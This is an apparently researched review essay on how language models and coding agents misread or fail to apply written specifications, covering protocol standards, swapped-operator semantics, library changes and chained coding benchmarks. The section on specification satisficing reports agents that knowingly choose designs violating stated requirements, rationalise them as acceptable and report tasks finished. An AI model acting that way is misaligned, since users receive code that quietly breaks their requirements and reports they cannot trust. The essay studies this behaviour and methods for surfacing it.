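The models could nearly always find the next step in a clear table, but they struggled to find it in prose. On average, they scored 38 percent on these questions with no text, 42 percent with passages ChatGPT picked, 52 percent with the researcher's passages and 94 percent with the table. With ChatGPT's passages, then, they did hardly better than they did from memory of these well-known protocols. This is probably a concern for anyone who has one model condense a specification before another works from it.

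Chen and colleagues conclude that understanding documents is the main bottleneck. Some wrong answers were clearly misreadings. For example, when a standard made a transition depend on two conditions, models sometimes gave only one.

But the fall from 94 to 52 percent probably overstates how often the models misread the text. The table of transitions was also the answer key, so a model that had it could copy the expected wording. A model that had only the prose had to choose its own wording and, for the four standards that do not name their states, define the same states as the researchers. Two automatic judges then decided whether its answer meant the same as the key. One measured how similar two phrases were and accepted "Disconnected" as a match for "Connected". The other was a language model, whose verdicts agreed with those of human raters in 98 percent of a sample of 50.

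Another problem with the scores for paths is that Chen and colleagues limited each answer to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words). In PPP, a protocol for direct connections between two machines, a question has 33 correct paths on average, with about 12 states and conditions in each. A complete answer would list around 400 items, many several words long, so it would hardly fit. They tested longer limits with only one model, and only on the questions about conditions, where the limit made little difference. The models also left out correct paths more often than they invented wrong ones, which is what a short limit would produce.

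The test also provides little evidence about missing transitions. The path questions cover every pair of states in each protocol, and the figures in the paper imply that about 240 of the 874 pairs have no path. The correct answer for those pairs is "none", but the paper gives no separate score for them. No question covers what a program should do when it receives a message that the standard does not provide for.

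### When the text leaves a choice

In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps and ambiguities, mostly in the specifications for 5G mobile networks. They write Δ(*s*, *m*) for the set of next states that a specification allows when message *m* arrives in state *s*. If the set has exactly one member, a model that expects a different state has misread the specification. If the set is empty, the specification has a gap. If it has two or more members, the specification has a fork, and programs can behave differently without anyone misreading it.

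For example, the standard for updating DNS, the Internet's address book, requires a server to increase a serial number after each update but does not specify the size of the increase. After an update with three changes, the DNS servers BIND and Knot increased the number by one and Technitium increased it by three. A test that accepts only an increase of one would fail Technitium, even though the standard allows both.

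Gaps in a specification can have worse consequences. In 5G, the core network can order a base station to end some of a phone's data sessions, but the specification has no rule for when one of those sessions has already ended. The base station software OpenAirInterface ignores that session and ends the others, while its competitor srsRAN rejects the order and disconnects the phone completely.

It would be useful if a model could point out such cases before it writes any code. Dang and colleagues gave entire specifications to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 and asked them to list what was underspecified. The models reported 530 problems, of which only 244, or 46 percent, were genuine. In another 185, the models mistook a choice that the specification deliberately leaves open for an omission. One report quoted the clause that leaves a decision to the network operator, but still listed that decision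 as underspecified. This resembles reading "may" as "must", because the model expected a fixed rule where the text offers a choice. In 30 more reports, the answer was in another document.

Dang and colleagues got better results with SpecLens, a program that goes through a procedure step by step and asks a model narrower questions, such as what triggers a transition, what its effects are and whether the text requires a single behaviour. With GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, it produced 197 proposals. Of these, 185 were supported by two experts or by a code review that found two existing programs handling the case differently. This 94 percent success rate may not be directly comparable with the unaided models' 46 percent, because the experts judged whether the specification settled each case, while the check on the unaided models also separated accidental omissions from choices deliberately left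 open. The unaided models also missed many problems. In four procedures where SpecLens had found 36 problems, Claude Opus 5 fully identified 14.

Whether a sentence is ambiguous can also depend on how much of the document the reader considers. Chen and colleagues give an example from SCTP, a protocol for sending data between two computers. Each computer chooses a number that the other must put on the packets it sends back. In one situation, the standard tells a computer to reply with the "same parameters" as in its first message. Read alone, this could mean that the reply carries the computer's own number, but the standard's rules for these numbers require the other computer's number. A program that uses the wrong one lets an attacker insert forged packets and take over the connection. Somebody who has the whole standard and still chooses the wrong number has therefore misread the sentence.

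### How many coding errors are misreadings

Several studies have sorted coding errors by cause. Their figures for misunderstanding vary widely, mainly because they define it differently.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) examined 333 faulty programs by three early models. It attributes 20.77 percent of the errors to misinterpretation. The figure was 15 percent for Codex, the strongest of the three, 23 percent for CodeGen and 24 percent for PanGu-Coder. The paper describes the 20.77 percent as a share of the faulty programs, but it must be a share of the error labels, because the percentages for all ten types of error add up to 100 even though more than a third of the programs had several types. Misinterpretation probably affected about 31 percent of the programs.

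Many of these errors were much cruder than confusing attempts with retries. In one task, the model had to convert a number to text using a given set of characters as digits, much as binary uses 0 and 1. PanGu-Coder's program just returned the single character at that position in the set, so it would fail almost any test.

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* that "misunderstanding and logic error" was the most common specific type of bug in all seven models they studied. For GPT-4, it accounted for about 88 percent of failures on a set of simple problems and 65 percent on a harder set. This category is too broad to measure misreading, because it includes programs where the model understood the problem but got the logic wrong. On the simple problems, more than half of the errors in the category were missed corner cases, such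 as an empty list.

One of the paper's examples of misunderstanding is doubtful. The task was to turn a series of positive integers into a single integer, and the prompt showed that (1, 2, 3) should become 123. The model's program multiplied its running total by ten and added the next number. This gives 123 for the example, but 30 instead of the expected 120 for (1, 20). As with the payment limit, the two readings give the same result on the obvious input, but here neither the instruction nor the example explicitly rules out the model's reading.

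The models in both studies are now very old. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six later ones, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 programming tasks. All six failed the same 114 tasks. In 45 of these (39 percent), Sharifloo and colleagues found that models had mistaken the task for a different kind of problem. One task asked whether a string of square brackets contained a sequence with at least one pair nested inside another. All six models treated it as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance. Such errors often occurred together with others, such as faulty or incomplete algorithms, which contributed to 67 of the failures.

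Even 39 percent may overstate misreading, because 76 of the 114 tasks came from a benchmark where many instructions were vague and the tests accepted only one interpretation, so a model could make a sensible choice and still fail. Llama 3.3 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on the other three benchmarks but better on this one, often because it took the instructions literally. In one task, the program had to go through all the addresses in a network. Llama 3.3's program did so, but Claude Sonnet 4's skipped two that programmers conventionally leave out.

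## Written rules that contradict what the model learned in training

Claude Sonnet 4 skipped those two addresses despite the instruction, probably because most of the network programs in its training data skip them.

Habits learned in training usually help a model meet a specification, because most specifications ask for things that thousands of existing programs already do. But when a rule matches the model's habit, a tester cannot tell which one the model followed. The tester has to change the rule so that following the habit gives the wrong result, as ICLWorld does with its three versions of each rule. Other tests alter a handbook for each task.

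In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of symbols that models learn thoroughly in training, such as + and −. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small version of the programming language C, with whole numbers, conditions and loops. The prompt contains a program and all the rules of the language, and the model has to work out what the program does without running it.

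Each rule describes one kind of step. The rule for addition, slightly simplified, is:

if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃

Here σ records the current value of every variable. The + inside the brackets is a symbol in the program, and the + in the condition is ordinary addition. To make the program's + mean subtraction, the researchers only need to change the condition to v₃ = v₁ − v₂.

One variant of the language swaps the meanings of familiar operators. The symbol + subtracts and − adds, and the same swap applies to multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or". The other variant replaces operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models have rarely seen, and the rules define each letter.

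### One program, two swaps

Take this short program:

```c
x = 7;
y = x + 2;
if (y > 4) z = 1 else z = 0;
```

Under the standard rules, y is 9, which is greater than 4, so z is 1. Swapping + with − and > with < makes the second line calculate 7 − 2, so y is 5. The third line then tests whether 5 is less than 4, which is false, so z is 0.

A model can also apply one swap and forget the other:

| Swaps the model applies | y | z |
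|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 0 |
| Only + and − | 5 | 1 |
| Only > and < | 9 | 0 |
| Neither | 9 | 1 |

A model that swaps only + and − correctly evaluates x + 2 as 5, but then compares 5 with 4 in the ordinary way and gets z wrong. Someone who sees the first step will assume that the model has understood the new rules, and may not notice the mistake in the second. A model that swaps only > and < gets y wrong but z right, because neither 5 nor 9 is less than 4, so a tester who checked only z would pass it. PLSemanticsBench catches both mistakes because it requires the correct final value for every variable.

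### Swapped operators and unfamiliar symbols

Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked whether the models understood the rules. The models matched rules to plain-English descriptions in a five-option multiple-choice test, with wrong options taken from similar rules where possible. Most of the 11 models scored close to 100 percent, even on the swapped rules, so their later failures are unlikely to come from misreading individual rules.

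The models then predicted the final values of the variables in 162 short programs the researchers had adapted from coding exercises. The rules came in two styles, a coarse one with 36 rules and a fine one with 78. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of programs each got right. In cells with two figures, the first is for the coarse rules and the second for the fine ones.

| Model | No rules | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
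|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 90 percent under the standard rules, but these results reach 100 percent. The abstract also reports drops of as much as 40 to 60 points under changed rules and more complex programs, but the Qwen 32B model's accuracy fell 92 points under the swap with the fine rules.

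A test with the standard rules proves little about whether a model uses them. GPT-5-mini had a near-perfect score with those rules, but it got every program right without seeing any rules. Its score fell by about 20 points under the swap.

With the fine rules, the Qwen 32B model lost 18 points when the symbols were unfamiliar and 92 when familiar symbols were swapped. Both variants require the model to look up what each symbol does, so a general weakness at using rules from a prompt should have hurt at least as much with unfamiliar symbols. The model could usually apply a new rule to a symbol that meant nothing to it, which suggests that most of its loss under the swap came from the meanings it had already learned for the symbols.

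Step-by-step reasoning did not help models follow the swapped rules. In the four models that do not reason by default, it raised accuracy under the standard coarse rules from less than 30 percent to between 70 and 78 percent. Under the swapped rules, none of the four scored above 8 percent with or without it. Reasoning apparently made the models better at running programs under the standard rules, even when they were supposed to use the swapped ones.

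The comparison between the variants is imperfect. A model can guess some unfamiliar symbols from their position, such as the assignment symbol. The swapped rules may also be harder to read, because the fine style uses the same sign with two meanings in one rule. The coarse style uses a different sign for ordinary addition, and QwQ scored 71 percent with the coarse style and 7 percent with the fine style. However, o3-mini did better with the fine style, so this can't be the whole explanation.

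The unfamiliar letters also take up more tokens than ordinary symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving GPT-4o mini a set of symbols that take one token each, but its accuracy did not improve.

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost completely overcame its prior on the short programs but did much worse on 165 randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. On these it scored 69 percent under the standard rules. With swapped operators it scored 26 percent under the coarse rules and 39 percent under the fine rules, and with unfamiliar symbols it scored 49 and 47 percent. Occasional reversions to an operator's ordinary meaning could explain much of the change. A model that makes this error once in every 100 operators will get most short programs right and most long ones wrong, so a short test can miss the error.

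### Choosing rules and writing out every step

In another task, the model had to list, in order, the rules needed to carry out a single statement. The swap lowered scores less on this task. With the fine rules, no model lost more than 9 points, though many scored below 50 percent even under the standard rules. A model can probably find the rule for + by looking for a rule that contains +, without working out what the rule does. Choosing the right rule is therefore weaker evidence that a model follows it than getting the right result is.

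The hardest task was to write out the full trace of a program, with the rule and the value of every variable at each step. Only four models got any traces completely right, and even on the short programs the best score was 35 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the fine rules.

Gemini scored 35 percent in both changed variants and 32 percent under the standard rules, so the learned prior had little to do with its difficulty here. A single mistake makes a whole trace wrong, so even a low error rate per step would produce a low score.

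### Predicting whether a program runs

These tasks need many steps, so failing them does not show that a model cannot apply the rules at all. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for a much shorter answer. The model had to say whether the program runs and, if not, which rule it violates.

They took 491 of the same programs and made five faulty copies of each. One copy divides by zero, one takes a remainder after division by zero, and one uses an undefined variable. The other two place a loop command, "break" or "continue", outside any loop. They tested nine open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters.

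The three strongest models scored at least 97 percent on the short programs under the standard rules. Across all the models, the median loss was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with unfamiliar symbols. The larger loss with unfamiliar symbols is the reverse of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench and seems to be evidence against the explanation based on priors.

The reversal probably comes from the choice of errors. Of the six kinds of program (one valid and five faulty), only division by zero depends directly on a swapped symbol. A model that ignored the swap completely would still get most of the other five kinds right and score about 83 percent. The three strongest models scored between 71 and 81 percent, as expected if they mostly ignored the swap. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap.

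Unfamiliar symbols affect more of the answers. A model cannot tell that "break" is in the wrong place unless it looks up which symbol means "break", and accuracy fell most on errors involving "break" and "continue". Weaker models often failed at this. But the version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B scored 98 percent with unfamiliar symbols and the coarse rules, close to its 99 percent under the standard rules. It scored 77 percent with swapped operators, so familiar symbols with changed meanings gave it more trouble than unfamiliar ones.

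The scoring required the exact rule number. In one case, the same model correctly reported a remainder after division by zero but was marked wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Mistakes like this were a minority. On the short programs, the strongest models' most common error was to declare a faulty program valid.

### Libraries that change after training

A more ordinary conflict arises when a software library changes after a model's training. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains that the training data contains years of code for older versions, much of which programmers never update. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22 percent of deprecated calls, which a library's developers advise against and may later remove. Models pick up these habits, and according to the survey *Challenges and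 Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025), they tend to use an older Python syntax for declaring types instead of the newer one.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found six conversations in which real users asked for code for the latest version of a library, as if the model had up-to-date information. One user had trouble with the resulting code, traced the problem to an outdated version and sent the model a link to the documentation. Until then, the model may have had no information about the new version, so a test of whether a model applies a document has to supply that document.

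In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 270 real changes to popular Python libraries, all made after the models' training data ended. In one change, SciPy's developers removed its histogram function and told programmers to use NumPy's instead. The models had to write a short example that used the new or changed function.

Given only a brief description of the change, the models adopted it at least in part in 75 percent of the examples, and the code ran in 43 percent of those. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 93 and 66 percent. When the models were also prompted to reason first and then check their own code, the share that ran rose to about 74 percent.

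Even with this help, 976 of the 2,970 examples failed. In 781 of them, the model adopted the change but the code did not run. In the other 195, it did not adopt the change. Only about 32 of these, or about 3 percent of all failures, were plain reversions to the old call.

Wrong parameters (the inputs to a function) were much more common, at 27 percent of the 781. Some of these errors may come from the same habit, though less obviously. If a function keeps its name but its parameters change, a model can call the right function with its old parameters. This would resemble the swapped operators, where a familiar symbol has a new meaning.

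Ashik and colleagues found that such modified functions were the hardest, and they suggest this kind of conflict as a possible reason, but the evidence for that explanation is thin. With full documentation, code for modified functions ran 58 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for entirely new functions. Nearly all of that difference comes from one model, CodeLlama 13B, and without it both figures are about 63 percent. Models also failed more often to adopt changes to modified functions, but many of those changes concern a single parameter that a working example might not need.

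The habit a model learned in training is sometimes newer than what the written rule requires. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code that works with a specified version of a library, often an old one, so a model can fail by writing the newer call. Ashik and colleagues report that leading models succeeded on 48 to 51 percent of these tasks.

### Are the swapped operators too artificial?

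Few programmers would design a language in which + subtracts. Thimmaiah and colleagues reply that programmers can redefine operators in languages such as Python and C++, and they give an example that redefines + to subtract. That example is also invented, and real redefinitions usually stay closer to the ordinary meaning, such as using + to join two pieces of text.

Specifications that redefine familiar words are a better parallel. A specification may define a day as a working day, or count the first attempt as a retry. The model then has to apply that definition every time the word appears, despite its usual meaning.

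Artificial rules help find a cause, because the tester can be confident that the model did not learn them in training. They are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs, since in PLSemanticsBench the conflict affects almost every line. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* similarly criticizes tests that invent changes to libraries, such as renaming Python's square root function from math.sqrt to math.square_root. When models had full documentation and instructions to check their work, the real changes that Ashik and colleagues studied rarely made them write only the old call.

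However, that study made the conflict unusually easy to notice, because every prompt announced the change. In ordinary work, a coding agent first has to find out which version a project uses. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* notes that the version may be buried in a configuration file, or the model may have to infer it from the existing code.

An agent that can run its code has an advantage over the models in these studies. If it calls a function that no longer exists, it gets an error message and can look up the replacement. It gets no warning if the old call still runs but now does something different. Ashik and colleagues would have caught some of these cases, because they first had another model judge whether each example adopted the change at all. They then checked only whether the code ran, so an example that adopted part of the change and gave a wrong result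 would still have passed.

The studies also provide little evidence about the best current models. The strongest models in PLSemanticsBench were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The follow-up used only small and medium-sized open models, and the library study was limited to models with training data from before December 2023. A useful next test would give current models long programs with swapped operators, and projects that depend on a recently changed library without any mention of the change. The ICLWorld results for GPT-6 Astra are weak evidence that habits still matter, but they do not separate the effect of habit from other differences between the versions of each rule.

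## Turning requirements into code

An agent that has read a requirement correctly sometimes considers an implementation that would satisfy it, then chooses one that doesn't, for a reason the agent finds acceptable. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough.

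Their main example is a task for cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. The task was to add a way to keep the fields of a record that convert successfully and track the ones that fail. A method called `refine` would then return a new result, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". For example, if field *a* converts, fields *b* and *c* fail, and a user then supplies new values for *a* and *b*, `refine` should repair *b* and leave *a* unchanged.

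An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered that design, but rejected it because *c*, which was not in the new data, would lose its original error. The task did not require keeping this error. The agent instead merged all the new data into the original input, which can overwrite *a*. In its reasoning, it called this design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and decided that a field was preserved as long as it remained in the result. The code failed two of 69 hidden tests, so the whole task counted as a failure. A later version of the agent's code kept the error and also left *a* unchanged, so the two goals were compatible.

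Wang and Zhang define satisficing by three conditions. Let *D* be the task description and *r* a requirement in it.

1. The agent considers a choice *a*⁺ that meets *r*, given what *D* states.
2. The agent commits to another choice it has considered, *a*°, which does not meet *r*, given what *D* states.
3. The agent accepts *a*°. This means that *a*° meets *r* under the agent's own premises at that moment, *B*ₜ.

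*B*ₜ contains what the agent took from the description and whatever it has concluded while working. Conditions 2 and 3 can hold together only if *B*ₜ includes a premise that does not follow from *D*. In the cattrs task, the added premise was that overwriting a field still preserves it. The agent began with a correct reading and changed it to fit a design it preferred, which is different from misreading a sentence.

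The added premise also makes self-review unreliable. If the agent checks *a*° against *B*ₜ instead of *D*, the design passes again.

### Getting agents to report their departures

Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, pauses the agent just before it writes code and sends it a message in the name of the task's maintainers. The maintainers say they may revise the description and want the agent's advice. They ask where it concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the text states, what it chose, and why. This lets the agent report such a choice as advice, even if it considers its design acceptable and sees no mistake to admit. The cattrs agent now wrote that its choice "violates a strict reading" of the requirement.

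The next message reveals that the first did not come from the maintainers and that the description has not changed. It asks the agent to list alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check them against the text. The agent then carries out the plan and finishes the task.

Wang and Zhang used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reported satisficing in 61 of them, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105. The table sorts these reports by the agent's reason and gives invented examples of how each could excuse a fourth payment attempt in the online shop.

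| Reason | Possible excuse for a fourth attempt | Luna's reports | DeepSeek's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The limit applies to each connection, and the fourth attempt opens a new one. | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Three failures in a row will never happen. | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | Four attempts are close enough to three. | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement asks for as few failed orders as possible. | 13 | 23 |

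These counts probably overstate how often the agents would have broken a requirement. The message encourages such reports, and the totals include choices the agent was still unsure about. Two other models labelled the reports, and a researcher checked only the cases where they disagreed. Nobody checked whether each reported design violated the description. Without SATISFIX, Luna solved 47.1 percent of the 61 tasks with a report and 40.9 percent of the other 52. Since it did no worse on the tasks with a report, many of the reported departures may have been harmless.

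SATISFIX raised Luna's average success rate over four runs from 44.3 to 50.2 percent, and DeepSeek's from 53.3 to 57.1 percent. In the first run, most of Luna's improvement came on the tasks with a report, where it solved 55.7 percent. It solved 42.3 percent of the others, hardly more than without help. On the 51 hardest tasks of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, SATISFIX helped five models each solve two to six more tasks. Three earlier methods, which ask a model to find mistakes in its own work, raised Luna's score on DeepSWE by at most two points.

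The adviser role seems to matter most. When Wang and Zhang asked Luna the same question directly, it solved 43.4 percent of the tasks, the same as in its first run without help. With the adviser role but no request to reconsider, it solved 47.8 percent, against 49.6 percent for the full method. This two-task difference in a single run is too small to show that the request to reconsider adds anything. Reconsidering may even lower performance when an agent has many choices to revisit. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek reconsidered at least three reported choices, it solved 44.4 percent with SATISFIX and 54.2 percent without it.

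Luna still failed about half the tasks with the method. Satisficing therefore explains only some of its failures, unless the method misses most cases.

### Rules the user never wrote down

In the cattrs task, the agent broke a stated rule, but users often leave rules out, and the model has to supply them. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested how much it helps to write such rules down first.

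The study's 72 participants had all taken courses in requirements engineering. Each used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write one of two small Python programs. One program suggests meeting times, and the other checks whether a set of requests can share limited resources. The program descriptions were deliberately vague. For instance, meetings had to respect "typical working hours".

Participants were split into three groups of 24. One group started prompting immediately. A second first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third filled in a full template, which also asked for functional requirements, invariants (properties that hold in every valid run), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and exceptions, and tie-breaking rules. Each program was then run on 33 hidden tests, and participants predicted how well theirs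 would do.

| Preparation | Average tests failed, of 33 | Reduction in failures | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.54 | – | +22.8 points |
| Light template | 19.67 | 8.7% | +5.7 points |
| Full template | 11.38 | 47.2% | −22.2 points |

The failure rate on tests of invariants fell the most, from 93 percent without a template to 31 percent with the full template. Still, only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

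The hidden tests relied partly on what Onagh and Nayebi call "plausible domain rules", which the descriptions did not state. A programmer who decides that typical working hours end at six could fail a test written for five. The full template's headings also closely match the kinds of error the tests checked for, so participants who used it had a guide to where rules were missing. This is a reasonable way to show that thinking about such rules helps, but it provides little evidence of how often a model breaks a rule it has received. A simple comparison of the three conditions was highly significant, but the full template's advantage was not statistically significant in an adjusted analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons.

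Writing a rule down does not ensure that it is included in the prompt. On average, participants with the full template mentioned only 60 percent of the items in their specifications when they prompted ChatGPT, and those with the light template mentioned 45 percent.

Onagh and Nayebi conclude that the full template improved people's judgment of the code. But participants who used it underestimated the code by about as much as those without a template overestimated it. The paper's figures imply that participants without a template expected to pass about 58 percent of the tests and passed 35 percent, while those with the full template expected 43 percent and passed 66 percent. Underestimating the code is safer, since a doubtful programmer is more likely to check it, but the light template produced the most accurate predictions.

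Participants then had to add a new rule. In one task, Friday meetings could no longer start after 3 p.m. In the other, at least one resource had to stay free. The revision broke something that had worked before in two of the 24 programs written without a template, two written with the light template, and four written with the full template.

Onagh and Nayebi report that the full template made this damage less severe. Judging from their averages, each affected program lost about one passing test with the full template and four or five with the light one. But the programs written without a template also lost about one each. With only eight affected programs, these differences could easily be due to chance. Programs written with the full template also had more passing tests to lose.

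After the revision, the light template's average on a five-point scale of test results rose from 2.55 to 3.96, close to the full template's 4.13. The average without a template was 2.33. These results fit poorly with the conclusion that light structure barely helps.

### Building on earlier mistakes

An agent that chooses the wrong design usually reports the task as finished, and the next request then starts from its code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures the effect on later requests, using 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects.

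Each request came from consecutive changes to a project, combined until both its tests and its source code had changed. A combination was kept only if the new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote a specification from the tests, using the developers' messages and discussions as hints but without seeing their code.

The agent receives the 20 specifications one at a time, each in a fresh conversation that includes the code it has produced so far. Hidden tests check the code after each specification, but the agent never sees the results, and the next specification follows whether or not the code passed.

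On average, the ten agents finished 51 percent of the chains with code that passed every test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67 percent, and GPT-6 Astra managed 53 percent. Only 39 percent of attempts got through the whole chain without missing a requirement or breaking earlier behaviour.

Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51 percent with a 95 percent success rate on single requests. The gap is less surprising than this comparison makes it look, because small error rates compound here too. An agent that succeeds on 95 percent of requests would complete 20 independent requests without a failure only 36 percent of the time. The drop from 95 to 51 percent is therefore not evidence that one mistake causes another.

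Better evidence comes from giving agents the same request on different code. When earlier work had passed its tests, agents did only about one point worse on their own code than on the developers' code. After a mistake that nobody had pointed out, agents failed the next request 18 points more often. Part of this increase arises because difficult requests tend to follow each other, so Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents those same requests on the developers' code. Agents failed 9 to 19 points less often there than on the faulty code, which is good evidence that the earlier mistake does harm.

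In the online shop, for example, suppose the agent has mistakenly allowed four payment attempts and is next asked to email customers after the final failure. In a fresh conversation, it sees four attempts in the code and no sentence limiting them to three, so it sets the email to go out after the fourth.

Agents tend to leave such mistakes uncorrected, and eventually fixed only 14 to 33 percent of their test failures. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that verification had failed and let them repair the code once, average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. Other agents reviewing the code could not reliably provide this warning. Seven of the ten models tested as reviewers accepted at least 77 percent of wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41 to 58 percent of correct ones.

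Nearly all the models failed most often by breaking behaviour that the current request did not concern. This is only partly a failure to apply a specification, because the agent could no longer see the earlier specifications and had to infer from the code what to preserve.

Agents also break earlier behaviour when the earlier requests are still in the conversation. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in which a user gradually adds requirements within one conversation. When a request contained new information, agents implemented the new behaviour on the first try in 77.3 percent of cases. But 11.4 percent of requirements that agents had previously met failed a later check. Missing requests therefore cannot explain all such failures, although an agent may still lose track of a request in a long conversation.

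Feng and colleagues also report a lower repair rate than Cuadron and Gupta. When a stage of a task failed and the agent received a report of what was wrong, only 15.4 percent of stages became fully correct within two revisions. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, agents told only that verification had failed repaired between 28 and 60 percent of newly failing tests, depending on the model. The standards differ, because Feng and colleagues count a stage as repaired only if every requirement so far works and the program's original behaviour is intact. In 20.9 percent of cases where an agent fixed the requirement in question, another requirement was still unmet.

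### Is the specification at fault?

Many of these failures may come from specifications that omit a rule, or that allow several behaviours when the tests accept only one. The obvious remedy is to write more detailed specifications.

In Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that this remedy saves little work, because a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. Her example is Symphony, a project that OpenAI invites readers to have an agent build from a specification. The specification lists database fields, gives formulas and includes whole algorithms in pseudocode, and it is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after she had Claude fix them, the program still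 made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

The argument is persuasive when a user cares about every detail of a program's behaviour. Even Symphony's formula for the delay before a retry depends on which run counts as attempt 1. The delay is 10 seconds for attempt 1 and doubles with each further attempt, up to a maximum. The first retry waits 10 seconds if it counts as attempt 1, and 20 seconds if the original run does.

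But a requirement can be exact without describing a whole program. The shop's payment limit takes one sentence to state, and the programmer can still write a loop, use a library or add a delay between attempts. Many of a business's most important rules are just as short and exact.

Gonzalez's failed build also does not show whether the specification omitted something or Claude failed to apply it. Her other example, the data format YAML, suggests that a detailed specification is not enough to ensure compliance. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a set of compliance tests, yet she notes that most programs that read it still do not fully comply.

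More detail does not always improve a model's code either. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) made prompts worse by replacing precise words with vague ones, deleting a constraint or adding typing errors. They tested ten models, most of them small or old. On HumanEval, a set of short exercises, the changes fixed 40 programs for every 100 they broke. On LiveCodeBench, which has longer competition problems, the changes fixed 99 for every 100 they broke.

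In one problem, a traveller has to visit every city by the shortest route. Given the original text, a model used the length of the longest single road instead of the longest path. When Akli and colleagues deleted the upper limit on road lengths from the text, the model chose the right algorithm. They suggest that such details can lead a model to the wrong standard solution.

The near-perfect balance on LiveCodeBench could arise because small changes in wording shuffle which problems a model solves. However, Akli and colleagues found 69 problems where changes consistently helped across several models. The LiveCodeBench result still gives little reason to expect a model to cope when a refund policy leaves out a rule. Competition problems often repeat the same information in the description, the constraints and the examples, whereas a policy may mention gift cards only once.

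Feng and colleagues compared giving agents a complete specification with requesting the same final program gradually. Agents succeeded on 40.3 percent of tasks when they received everything at the start, 51.6 percent with gradual requests, and 64.1 percent with gradual requests and failure reports. If missing information were the main problem, the complete specification should have done best. However, the evaluator requested only behaviour that the program still lacked, so agents also learned from each request what remained to be done.

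The audit by Cuadron and Gupta allows a more direct test of the objection. They first checked whether models could satisfy each specification without seeing the tests, starting from the developers' code. Claude Opus 4.8 tried each specification eight times, and GPT-5.6 Sol then tried those Claude never solved eight times each. Between them, the two models solved 78 percent of the 4,404 specifications in the final benchmark.

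Three models from different companies then read each specification alongside its hidden tests and judged whether it gave a competent engineer all the relevant behaviour without dictating how to write the code. All three accepted 74.6 percent of the specifications on first reading. Two models rewrote most of the others until all three reviewers accepted the same text, and Cuadron and Gupta discarded the 62 still in dispute. The objection therefore had some basis, since at least one reviewer found something missing in about a quarter of the original texts.

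Missing information in the specifications explains much less of the failure after the audit. When agents started from the developers' code, the ten models passed between 93 and 97 percent of the requests in the sample. In the blind attempts, both models had failed on about 20 percent of the specifications in the benchmark. Yet when agents reached these specifications in a chain, they passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the ones the models had solved. If those specifications lacked necessary information, the difference should have been much larger.

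The results for rewritten specifications are less informative. Agents passed the rewritten specifications about as often as the unchanged ones, which could mean that the missing details never mattered or that the rewriting added them. Finding out which would require testing the agents on the original versions too.

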